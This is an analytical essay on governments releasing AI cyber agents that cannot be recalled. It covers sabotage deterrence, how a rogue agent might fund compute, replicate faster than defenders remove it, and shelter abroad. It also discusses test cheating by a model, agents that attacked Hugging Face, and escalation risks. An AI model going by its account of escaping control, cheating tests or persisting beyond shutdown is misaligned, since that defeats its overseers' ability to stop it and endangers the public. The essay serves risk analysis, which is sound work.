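In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain a decisive lead in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because the project could threaten them whether it succeeded or its owner lost control of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

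They describe increasingly severe measures. A state would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly interfere with training so that the finished AI performed poorly. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. As a later resort, it could physically attack the data centres, though they think this would probably be unnecessary.

MAIM depends on sabotage disabling the AI. Cutting off a data centre's power would do so, at least for a while. Secret interference with training is less predictable. It might produce a model so weak that its owner abandons it and loses months of work, or one that keeps most of its abilities but is worse at following instructions or respecting limits. If the owner deployed that second kind of model without noticing the damage, the sabotage would have helped cause the loss of control that MAIM aims to prevent.

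Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, but a broken centrifuge only stops enriching uranium, whereas a damaged AI agent may keep acting. The saboteur might not be able to tell whether the agent had stopped. Sabotage could also make an accident more likely indirectly, if a government skipped safety tests to make up for months of lost work.

Another objection is that secret sabotage makes a poor public threat, because a rival can't be deterred by something it doesn't know about. If a training run fails, the engineers may blame a software error and start again, without learning that another country wanted them to stop. The saboteur could claim responsibility, but the HACCA paper argues that proving access in a cyber threat helps the victim remove that access.

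Supporters of MAIM can reply that the threat doesn't depend on any particular secret. Large data centres stay in one place and are hard to hide, so a government can threaten to attack them openly without revealing anything about its spies or hackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to make the series of measures clear in advance, so a rival knows what to expect if it continues.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend mainly on the threat of open attack. Such an attack would damage important infrastructure in another country, possibly a nuclear-armed one, and that country's leaders might doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Secret sabotage could still delay a project, as Stuxnet did in Iran, without deterring the government running the project.

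MAIM would also be of little use once a government had released an agent that could keep running elsewhere. The proposal concerns large projects that a rival can find. Destroying the data centre where engineers trained the agent would not stop copies already running on other people's computers.

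## Could a released AI keep running without its makers?

A released AI agent could probably run for weeks on money and computers that its government had set aside for it. Running for years without that help would be much harder, because the agent would have to pay for computing power, replace its copies faster than defenders removed them, coordinate those copies and keep its original goal. Researchers have seen AI agents do some of these things separately, mostly where nobody was trying to stop them, but no agent is publicly known to have done them all.

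### Going rogue and staying rogue

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 never left OpenAI's computers. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay about what such agents might do next, points out that they didn't copy their own parameters or look for replacement computers, which would have made sense if they had wanted to survive a shutdown. The essay calls them rogue but not "sovereign" because someone could still have shut them down. They weren't rogue by the stricter definition used here, but the essay is right to distinguish escaping control from remaining outside it.

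*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. A Level 1 agent runs on accounts and computers that a sponsor provides, and it stops when the sponsor cuts them off. A Level 2 agent earns its own running costs but still depends on one host, who can shut it down however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can set up copies elsewhere, so it can survive the loss of one machine. A Level 4 agent also changes its methods as defenders and markets change. The OpenAI agents were at Level 1, despite their skill at hacking.

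A government could release an agent at any of these levels, but a Level 1 agent would last only as long as the supplies it started with. The Hyperdimensional essay describes people its writer has met, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release self-sustaining agents on purpose, either as performance art or because they are convinced that computation can't be dangerous. This is one writer's recollection, and the people aren't governments, but accounts of anyone planning a deliberate release are rare.

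### Computing power and money

The Hyperdimensional essay considers the cost of running a large AI model the only built-in limit on how far such agents could multiply.

Under Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, an agent can fund itself if its expected revenue at least covers its costs, which include running the model, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and an efficient model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and those costs would barely break even, though the two figures come from different systems.

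A cyber weapon would need far more. An early system would use tens to hundreds of top-end AI chips, according to the HACCA model. If an agent rented 50 of them at $2 an hour each, an invented but plausible price, it would pay $16,800 a week, as much as 84 of those blogging agents earned. The computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of two or three each year, so after two years the same work might cost between $1,900 and $4,200 a week.

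A released AI would probably struggle to cover its running costs through honest work. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees. According to the Hyperdimensional essay, competition between agents would drive down the price of simple online jobs, and many agents would probably turn to crime. Theft might pay much better, but it would also give more people a reason to hunt for the agent.

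Money is a smaller problem if a government is willing to provide it. The HACCA model's scale puts a standard operation by a capable state at up to $10 million, which would pay the $16,800 weekly bill for more than 11 years. An agent with a fund like that would depend on its maker's money, so it wouldn't be self-sustaining, but nobody could recall it. A cloud company could still close the agent's accounts, and the payments might lead investigators back to the government.

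### Replacing copies faster than defenders remove them

Defenders could still eliminate an agent with plenty of money if they kept finding its copies. Qu and colleagues argue that a group of copies can persist when new ones appear faster than defenders take old ones down.

A small difference between the rate at which copies multiply and the rate at which defenders remove them has a large effect over time. Suppose a government releases 100 copies, which add 20% to their number each week. If defenders remove 25% a week, about seven copies will be left after a year. If defenders remove only 15%, there will be more than 1,200. Real removals would be less regular, because a weakness that all the copies share might let defenders remove most of them at once.

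The best evidence on copying comes from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), in which models broke into machines on an isolated test network and installed working copies of themselves. In one case, a single human instruction started a chain of such copies. These results were a big advance on the 2025 RepliBench tests, in which agents could rent cloud computers but failed the providers' identity checks.

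The experiments give evidence about only one of the two rates, because no defender was trying to remove the copies. The researchers also supplied the machines and used models whose parameters the agent could access, such as the open-weight Qwen. An agent running on a closed model would first have to steal its own parameters from the company that guards them, unless a government releasing it deliberately gave it the parameters.

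A weapon would also have a harder time surviving than the agents Qu and colleagues consider. An agent that quietly writes blog posts might run for months before anyone objected. One that attacks a country's electricity supply gives that country, its allies and every company whose network it passes through a reason to find it. The more damage an agent does, the higher its removal rate is likely to be.

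### Working together towards a lasting goal

Copies that can't communicate might duplicate each other's work or expose each other. OpenAI's agents organised themselves without human help, but they were all on one company's network. Copies in several countries would have to communicate through systems that other people own and monitor.

Keeping the same goal may be harder still. A released agent has to adapt to keep up with defenders, who will have newer AI every few months. Qu and colleagues warn that today's agents often lose existing abilities when they modify themselves. The agent could instead switch to a newer open-weight model, but that model might refuse the order or interpret it differently.

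Competition for money could also change what the agents do. Suppose half the copies attack country X and the other half earn money. The earners can afford more new copies, so after a while most of the population descends from them. This can happen without any copy rejecting its orders. A government that released the agents for sabotage might find a year later that most of them were making money through crime instead.

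Spore.fun, a small real-world case launched in 2024, runs agents that have their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, fund themselves by selling digital tokens, and create successors. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), some of these agents survived, others died out, and the descendants came to behave differently from one another. They also exploited quirks in the platforms they used. Because the agents run on a network that supports them, and some buyers may have paid for the novelty, Spore.fun is weak evidence on whether a hunted agent could survive. But it suggests that a goal can change over a few generations without anyone tampering with it.

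### When could an agent run a month-long campaign?

The HACCA forecast of 2028 to 2030 depends on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It takes one month of work, or 192 hours, at a 50% success rate as a rough target for an agent that could run a whole cyber campaign. The calculation is:

Date = start + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

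The logarithm is the number of times the horizon must double. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks. Reaching 192 hours would take about 4.9 more doublings. At seven months each, that is 34 months, or late 2028. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025, doubling every eight months. Reaching 192 hours from there would take 7.2 doublings, which moves the date to 2030.

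Newer figures imply earlier dates. In January, METR (2026) revised its software measurements and found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period, but about every 131 days since 2023. The HACCA forecast used a rate close to the slower one. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the update estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

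| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date for 192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Software: 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 131 days | 4.9 | September 2027 |
| Software: 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 2.3 | March 2028 |
| Software: 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.3 | July 2027 |
| Cyber: 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
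| Cyber: 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 3.6 months (assumed) | 7.2 | August 2027 |

The last row is only an illustration, because it applies the new software rate to cyber tasks. AISI's starting figure is also old, covering models released up to October 2025, before Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion.

The date depends less on the target length than on the doubling time. A six-month campaign would need another 2.6 doublings, which at the fastest rate would move the date from July 2027 to spring 2028. Researchers have repeatedly expected progress to be slower than it was. In January, Cotra guessed that the best software horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one in five chance of passing 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November it was about 40 hours.

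### Why the forecast may mislead

The measurements have become unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range spans 13 months of progress. There were too few long tasks for a more precise estimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the older set took people 16 hours or more.

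Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test or broke the rules more often than any other public model METR had run on the same software (METR, 2026). Metavert lists three resulting estimates of its horizon: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach the 192-hour target in September 2027 by the first estimate and in December 2026 by the second. By the third, it had already passed the target.

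METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and it isn't obvious which is closest for a weapon. Stealing the answers to an engineering task doesn't count as doing the work, but a military might be happy with an agent that reaches its objective by an unexpected route. Such an agent would also be more likely to ignore the limits in its orders.

Even an accurate 50% horizon could overstate what an agent can do. Some steps in an attack allow only one attempt because a failure alerts the defenders. If an operation has ten such steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole operation will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. Requiring an 80% success rate shortens GPT-5.2's horizon from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes, which would move the original software date from late 2028 to mid-2030.

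It could also underestimate an agent's chances of success. If an agent can safely retry a step, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail only once in 1,024 times. An agent with hundreds of copies could try many targets at once and would need only a few of them to be weak. Cheaper computing therefore makes attacks more likely to succeed even if the model doesn't improve.

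The larger problem is that a time horizon doesn't measure survival. The tests give an agent a computer, a clear task and no opponent, so they don't show whether it could earn enough to keep running for a month while people searched for it. Faisal reports that no model in METR's November update met the standard on work that needs judgement and has no checkable answer, and deciding when to hide, spend or move is largely work of that kind. The dates in the table are best read as the earliest that an agent might run a long campaign with support, and independence would probably come later.

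### Which governments could build one?

A government that wants to release an agent no one can recall needs the model's parameters, because a company that sells only access can end that access. Companies in the United States and China train leading models, and either government might obtain the parameters by contract or by force of law. Other countries would mostly have to steal a closed model or download an open-weight one.

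Anyone relying on a downloaded model would have to wait only a few months for it to match the best closed ones. The HACCA forecast puts open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If closed models reached the 192-hour horizon in July 2027, open-weight models would follow between October 2027 and February 2028.

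Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Mythos Preview suggests how much a country gains from having the best model. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding new ones was unclear. A lead of that size could decide a particular operation, though it wouldn't keep a determined government out of the field for years.

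Computers are not much of an obstacle either, at least at first. At the invented price above, renting 50 top-end chips would cost less than $900,000 a year, which almost any government could afford. Turning a model into a dependable weapon takes more skill. The system that attacked Taiwan needed careful adjustment by its operators. An agent without operators would have to be dependable by the time its makers released it. The United States and China are most likely to build such an agent first, though they also have the most to lose if it spreads.

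### Shelter in another country

An agent could lower its removal rate by running in a country whose government won't help remove it. Police usually can't seize a server abroad without local help, and a government on bad terms with their country might refuse.

The HACCA model describes the risks of retaliation and of the agent turning on its host. Sheltering the agent would also take up chips and electricity that the host could use for something else. It would give the host little to bargain with, because the host couldn't stop copies in other countries.

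The governments least able to remove an agent are also unlikely to have much of what it needs. A state that has lost control of part of its territory may be unable to remove an agent there, but it probably doesn't have reliable power or many data centres with AI chips. A strong hostile state has both, but it also has more to lose from retaliation. North Korea, which the HACCA model singles out as a possible host, falls between these cases. Advanced chips are scarce there, and the government would probably want them for its own hackers.

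A government that shelters an agent also gains power over it. If all the surviving copies run in one country, that country's government can shut the agent down by cutting the electricity, so the agent is no longer outside everyone's control. A government that releases an agent and then hosts it at home would likewise regain the power to stop those copies, but it would also be keeping evidence of its involvement on its own territory.

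### Could agents take over the internet?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known warning that a released AI could keep running without its makers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The swarm he imagines is as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He argues that AI has been improving much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors.

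Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "a zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves out and run in the wild. He argues that the models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, disagrees. He told CBS News that humans couldn't unplug a deployed model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers.

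Coxon and Tait both overstate their case. Thousands of ordinary computers couldn't each run a leading model, so Coxon's picture is wrong for the most capable systems, though the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a botnet doesn't need a model on every machine. Tait's "zero" is too low because data centres rent machines to strangers every day.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls Amodei's warning "not a credible warning" because it doesn't explain how the takeover would work or how the botnet would persist and escape the police. This is the best of the objections. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that agents can attack targets nobody chose, but those agents stopped when OpenAI stopped them, so it isn't evidence that agents can persist.

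Other critics accept that the agents are dangerous but think people can manage them. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne argues that an AI that can hack everything wouldn't necessarily control everything. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and look for unusual behaviour, though this would make the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, replies that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing, which supports her argument.

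*Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focuses on persistence. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises its view as being that the next big danger is agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, quotes the report's boldest sentence: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." This assumes that an agent could meet all the conditions at once while people tried to remove it, which Martin and Tait deny. During 2026, the evidence on whether agents can copy themselves and carry out long tasks has moved towards the CNAS view, but there is little new evidence on whether they can earn income or survive a determined search, mainly because few people have tested either.

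The agents CNAS describes also "pursue open-ended, evolving survival", in another phrase Hermes quotes. A government would want the agent to survive so that it could carry out its mission, but an agent whose aims evolved around its own survival might stop pursuing any goal involving country X.

Most of this dispute is about an AI that escapes by itself. Tait's objection is much weaker if a government gives the agent its own parameters, rents the first data centre and pays the first year's bills. This support does little to weaken Martin's objection, because the botnet would still have to survive everyone trying to shut it down, and the government that released it couldn't help with that.

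## Could such an attack bring down a government or start a war?

An AI agent that wrecked a country's computer systems would probably not bring down its government. No known cyberattack has toppled a government, and victims have very rarely responded with military force. Most of those attacks ended quickly, though, and their makers could often have stopped them. An agent that its makers could not recall would be most dangerous to a government that was already failing, or to two nuclear powers already in a crisis with each other.

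### From technical damage to political collapse

Damage to computers threatens a government only if services that people depend on fail and the government can't restore or replace them for long enough to cause real hardship. The public must then turn against the government, or the officials, soldiers and business leaders who keep it in power must desert it. Authority breaks down when people stop obeying, for example because the police ignore orders or a rival group takes charge.

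An AI agent would mainly affect whether services fail and how long they stay down. The HACCA paper considers several kinds of damage, the simplest of which is destroying data on many networks at once. A more ambitious attack would target a whole sector, such as finance, and falsify records as well as delete them. If an attack interrupted power or transport, repairs could take weeks, because engineers may have to reprogram industrial equipment one machine at a time. Permanently destroying equipment is much harder, since many factories and power plants have mechanical safety devices that software can't override.

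Even enormous losses may not threaten a government. The HACCA paper cites an estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's that a major attack on finance could cost the United States about $1.1 trillion over five years. That averages $220 billion a year, less than 1% of the American economy. The economy shrank by about 4% in the recession that began in 2007, and the system of government survived. The average is a little misleading because most of the hardship would come early, and two weeks without working bank cards would frighten people far more than a year of slow growth.

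An agent that its operators could not recall could make recovery much harder. Repair crews normally assume that an attack is over, or soon will be. An agent still in the network could break systems again after each repair, so officials could never promise that the worst had passed. A directed agent could do this too, but its operators might stop it once they had achieved their aim.

People often don't blame their government for the damage an attack causes. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have caused far longer blackouts in Ukraine than any cyberattack has, but Ukrainians knew Russia was responsible and did not turn against their leaders. A smaller failure that looked like incompetence or corruption might do a government more harm.

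The choice of target may matter more than the quality of the weapon. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack has a 40% chance of causing a long failure of services. In a stable country, the public turns on the government in 10% of such cases, and authority breaks down in 10% of those. The chance of collapse is then 0.4%. A weapon that always caused a long failure would raise it only to 1%. If the original weapon hit a fragile country, where those two later chances were 50% and 40%, the chance of collapse would be 8%.

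### What past attacks did to governments

Five well-known attacks show how far along this path real cases have gone.

| Attack | What failed, and for how long | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, April and May 2007 | Websites of the parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers, on and off for about three weeks | The government stayed in power and kept to the decision that had provoked the attack |
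| Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers, for up to six hours | No political crisis over the power cut |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Electricity in part of Kyiv, for about an hour | No political crisis over the power cut |
| Costa Rica, from April 2022 | Tax and customs systems, for weeks | A state of emergency; the government refused to pay a ransom and survived |
| Albania, July 2022 | Online government services, for days | Albania broke off relations with Iran; its prime minister later won re-election |

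People can easily blame a cyberattack for political trouble that had other causes. Estonia's 2007 riots began before the cyberattacks, when the government prepared to move a Soviet war memorial in the capital. Ukraine's prime minister resigned four months after a cyberattack first cut power in the country, but he left because of corruption allegations and a collapsing coalition. Engineers had restored the electricity within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand.

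The attack on Costa Rica is the best test, because the attackers said they wanted to overthrow the government. Conti, a criminal gang, had first demanded a ransom, and it urged Costa Ricans to pressure their leaders. A new president took office three weeks into the attack. Importers fell back on paper forms, and some teachers protested because they hadn't received their full pay. At the end of May, another gang hit the public health service, which had to shut down its digital records.

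Services failed in Costa Rica and the government couldn't restore them for weeks, but the public did not turn against it in large numbers. The new president could blame both the criminals and his predecessor. The country had also just changed its leaders through an accepted process.

Iran's cyberattack on Albania damaged relations between the two states more than it weakened the Albanian government. Iran attacked because Albania was hosting an Iranian opposition group. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* recounts that Albania considered invoking Article 5, the NATO commitment to treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

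These cases are reassuring about functioning states that lose some services for days or weeks. They are much less informative about a country where soldiers' pay is already late, several armed groups compete for power, and the systems stay down for months, because none of the five governments faced anything like that.

They also don't cover an attack timed to disrupt an election. An agent ordered to "disrupt elections in country X" could corrupt the voter roll a week before the vote without cutting off anyone's power or water. The government would have to either postpone the vote, which would look like a power grab, or go ahead and get a result that the losers would reject. The outcome would depend on whether the parties, courts and army agreed on how to settle the dispute.

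### Why a poor record at coercion doesn't settle the question

States mostly use cyber operations to spy. Modern War Institute describes a dataset of 433 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Espionage made up 61% of them, and simple disruption, such as overloading a website, made up 28%. Only 10.7% were degradation attacks, which damage or destroy part of the target's systems. No incident scored above six on a severity scale whose maximum, ten, means massive loss of life.

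Cyber operations have rarely forced a rival government to change course. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016 and found that only 11, or 4%, appeared to win even a temporary concession. In all 11 cases the attacking state was also applying other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so hacking alone may never have won a concession.

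Concessions look rarer in newer data, falling from 4.5% of incidents to 2.8% when researchers expanded the dataset from 266 incidents to 433. Both percentages work out to about 12 concessions, so the added incidents seem to have included almost none. These percentages don't independently confirm the 4% figure, because the Cato Institute used an earlier version of the same dataset.

But to coerce a government, an attacker has to make a demand, show that it is behind the attack, and convince the victim that giving in will end it. An attacker can cause disorder without doing any of these things, as NotPetya did when it caused billions of dollars of damage without winning Russia any known concession from Ukraine. A government that releases an agent it can't recall has given up most of its ability to coerce, but the agent could still cause chaos.

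There have also been few real attempts to cause disorder. The 10.7% of incidents that involved degradation amount to about 46 attacks. If all 46 had been attempts to topple a government, each with a 6% chance of success, there would still be about a 1 in 17 chance that all of them failed. Most probably had much narrower aims, so the record is even weaker evidence of what a determined attempt could do. It also excludes criminal attacks, such as the one on Costa Rica, and any operation that stayed secret.

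The low severity scores are better evidence. In two decades of rivalry, states with strong reasons to hurt each other have caused no publicly known cyber disaster. Restraint explains some of this, but Russia had little reason for it after invading Ukraine in 2022. According to the HACCA paper, Russia's most important cyber operation of the war was a modest disruption of Ukrainian military communications at the start. Capable agents could make attacks more severe, but they would be starting from a low level.

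### Persuasion as a second route

An agent could also talk to people to try to turn them against their government. Two 2026 papers tested how well AI can change people's minds, and their results at first seem to conflict.

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people in Britain chatted with either an AI or a human persuader. On policy questions, AI moved people's attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points.

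The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which would suit an attacker who didn't care about the truth.

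In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. But when the researchers followed up in September, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to secret influence. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For some participants, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

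The single open conversation moved support for a basic income by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point. The plausible range for the hidden effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it might have been zero, although a more sensitive measure of attitudes detected a small shift.

The hidden arguments failed partly because people rarely saw them. The researchers added a daily economics story and suggested topics to create more openings for the message, but 40% of the group never saw it. People who saw it more often were no more persuaded. Some also noticed that something was wrong, rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did, and were less willing to keep using it.

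Together, the experiments show that AI is very persuasive once someone agrees to a long conversation about politics, but that most people seldom have one. A released agent would have even more trouble getting people's attention than Velez and colleagues did, because it wouldn't control a chatbot that people already used. It would have to approach strangers through fake accounts, and most of the state influence campaigns that Anthropic exposed in 2026 reached few real people.

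Neither study measured unrest. Changing your mind about a benefit payment, or giving away 21 pence more of a bonus, is a much smaller step than joining a riot or refusing to obey the police. Participants had also agreed to take part and faced no danger. The open conversations in both studies lasted minutes, and the hidden campaign concerned an issue that few Americans feel strongly about. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

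The averages could also hide strong effects on a small number of people, and unrest doesn't require a majority. If an agent pushed one adult in a thousand towards violence, that would be about three people in a study of 3,160, too few to notice. In a country with 20 million adults, it would be 20,000. There is no evidence that AI can do this, but these experiments could not have detected it.

Persuasion is probably more dangerous when it accompanies a real attack. About 22% of the incidents in the dataset of state cyber operations were linked to an information campaign. A false story about a stolen election is easier to believe if thousands of voters have just found their names missing from the roll. The agent would then only have to convince people that their own government was to blame, rather than change anyone's basic loyalties.

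### How a cyberattack could start a war

A state can start a war it didn't want in at least two ways. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes accidental escalation, in which a state commits a hostile act unintentionally because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control of its forces. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts on purpose but doesn't realise that it has crossed a line its rival considers vital. Deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent could involve both. The government might misjudge how its rival would react to the release, and it would not have chosen everything the agent attacked later.

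Most cyber conflicts have not escalated. Only 89 of the 272 operations in the Cato Institute study, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were low-level, such as defacing websites. Responses were usually no more severe than the original attack.

Cyberattacks can take the place of violence. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, the reaction included a wave of traffic that overloaded Turkish bank and government websites, which was much less dangerous than a missile strike. Lohn mentions the idea of cyber operations as a "pressure release valve" between rivals. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* describes survey experiments in which people responding to a military crisis chose cyber options more often to calm it than to make it worse.

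The HACCA paper accepts this record and expects most of it to hold for AI agents. It compares three ways a cyber operation might lead to a nuclear crisis.

| Target | The HACCA paper's assessment | What the lack of recall would add |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian systems, such as banks and hospitals | Governments would probably have time to calm the situation | The attacker could promise to stop but couldn't keep the promise |
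| Critical infrastructure, such as ports and power grids | A state willing to do this is probably ready for conventional war already | The agent might do it although no government had decided to go to war |
| Military systems connected with nuclear weapons | The most dangerous case, because the victim may fear a first strike and have little time to check | Nobody could withdraw the agent while the victim was deciding |

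Attacks on military systems are dangerous because the same satellites and networks often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An agent sent to disrupt an enemy's conventional communications could also disable part of the enemy's nuclear warning system. The enemy might conclude that somebody was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike, and launch its missiles to avoid losing them. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and in that time American leaders would have to detect it, interpret it and decide how to respond.

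A lot would have to go wrong for this to happen. Senior American officials have called the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems fairly minimal, because the old equipment has few connections to other networks. But in the 1990s, a firewall fault could have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. Modernisation will add connections, since commanders want faster communications and combined data from many sensors.

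AI agents could raise the risk of war by making intrusions easier and more common. Suppose that each intrusion into a military network has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a nuclear alarm. Ten intrusions would carry a risk of about 0.1%, and a thousand almost 10%. These odds are invented, and real intrusions aren't independent. Still, a government might accept the tiny risk of one operation without considering how many its AI agents would carry out.

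Each alarm would be more dangerous if officials had less time to respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to deal with. Waiting for better information is one of the most useful things officials can do in a nuclear crisis, and a fast-moving agent might make them feel that waiting was too risky.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state is more willing to use risky automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That fear would also give it more reason to interpret an intrusion into its military networks as the start of an attack. If two rivals both had this fear, one uncontrolled agent could frighten a government already considering an early launch.

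### When nobody can call the attack off

States' past restraint in cyber conflict is a poor guide to how an agent would behave when no government directs it. States kept these conflicts limited by choosing their targets, matching the severity of their rivals' attacks and stopping when the danger grew. An uncontrolled agent would do these things only if its instructions covered the situation and it still followed them. It could move from attacking websites to attacking a power grid if that were the best way to complete its task.

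The HACCA paper's reassurance about infrastructure is also weaker when an agent acts without orders. A government that orders an attack on a rival's ports has presumably thought about war, and the rival can infer something about its intentions. An agent's attack on the same ports might reveal nothing about what its government wants now. But the rival would see damage that usually means a state is ready to fight, and might prepare to fight as well.

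Ending the crisis would be harder too, because the attacker couldn't reassure its opponent that backing down would stop the attack. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that handing decisions to AI can destroy this reassurance if nobody can easily reverse them. The opponent's doubt about whether anyone can reverse them may be enough to destroy it. A government could settle that doubt by stopping its agent for a day, but without a working way to recall the agent, it could only offer its word.

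Suppose country X and its attacker agree to a ceasefire on Monday, and on Wednesday the agent shuts down a hospital's computers. The attacker says it no longer controls the agent. That might be true, but a government breaking the agreement would say the same thing. Country X's leaders would have to decide whether to believe a rival that had already attacked them in secret, and their own generals might be urging them to respond.

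A hotline between the two capitals would still help, but less than usual. The attacker could share the agent's design, its original orders and anything known about the location of copies, so that both countries could hunt for them. The two governments might then work together to remove the agent instead of confronting each other. But the attacker would have to confess early, give up military secrets and accept the blame. A government that had released the agent to avoid blame would be tempted to wait, and in a nuclear crisis there might not be time.

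The victim of a cyberattack would still decide whether to respond with military force, and past victims have held back even after billions of dollars of damage. This is the best reason to think that war would remain unlikely. This reason is weaker if the AI agent has disabled the systems that leaders need to see what is happening, or if leaders believe they will lose their own weapons by waiting.

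Country X might also blame the wrong state. The HACCA paper warns that agents could imitate other hackers' language, working hours and methods. A wrongly accused government could deny responsibility, but it couldn't stop the attacks, and Country X might take each new one as a sign of defiance.

If the real attacker saw two other countries moving towards war, it could quietly end the operation, provided it was using a directed agent. If it couldn't recall the agent, it would have to confess or hope that somebody else prevented the war.

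## Could the attack be traced and stopped?

Investigators could probably work out who released a large, long-running AI agent, but perhaps not soon enough to settle a crisis. Stopping the agent would be harder, since defenders would have to remove its copies while keeping essential services running. A government found to have released it could not escape blame under international law just by saying that the AI had acted alone.

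### How investigators identify an attacker

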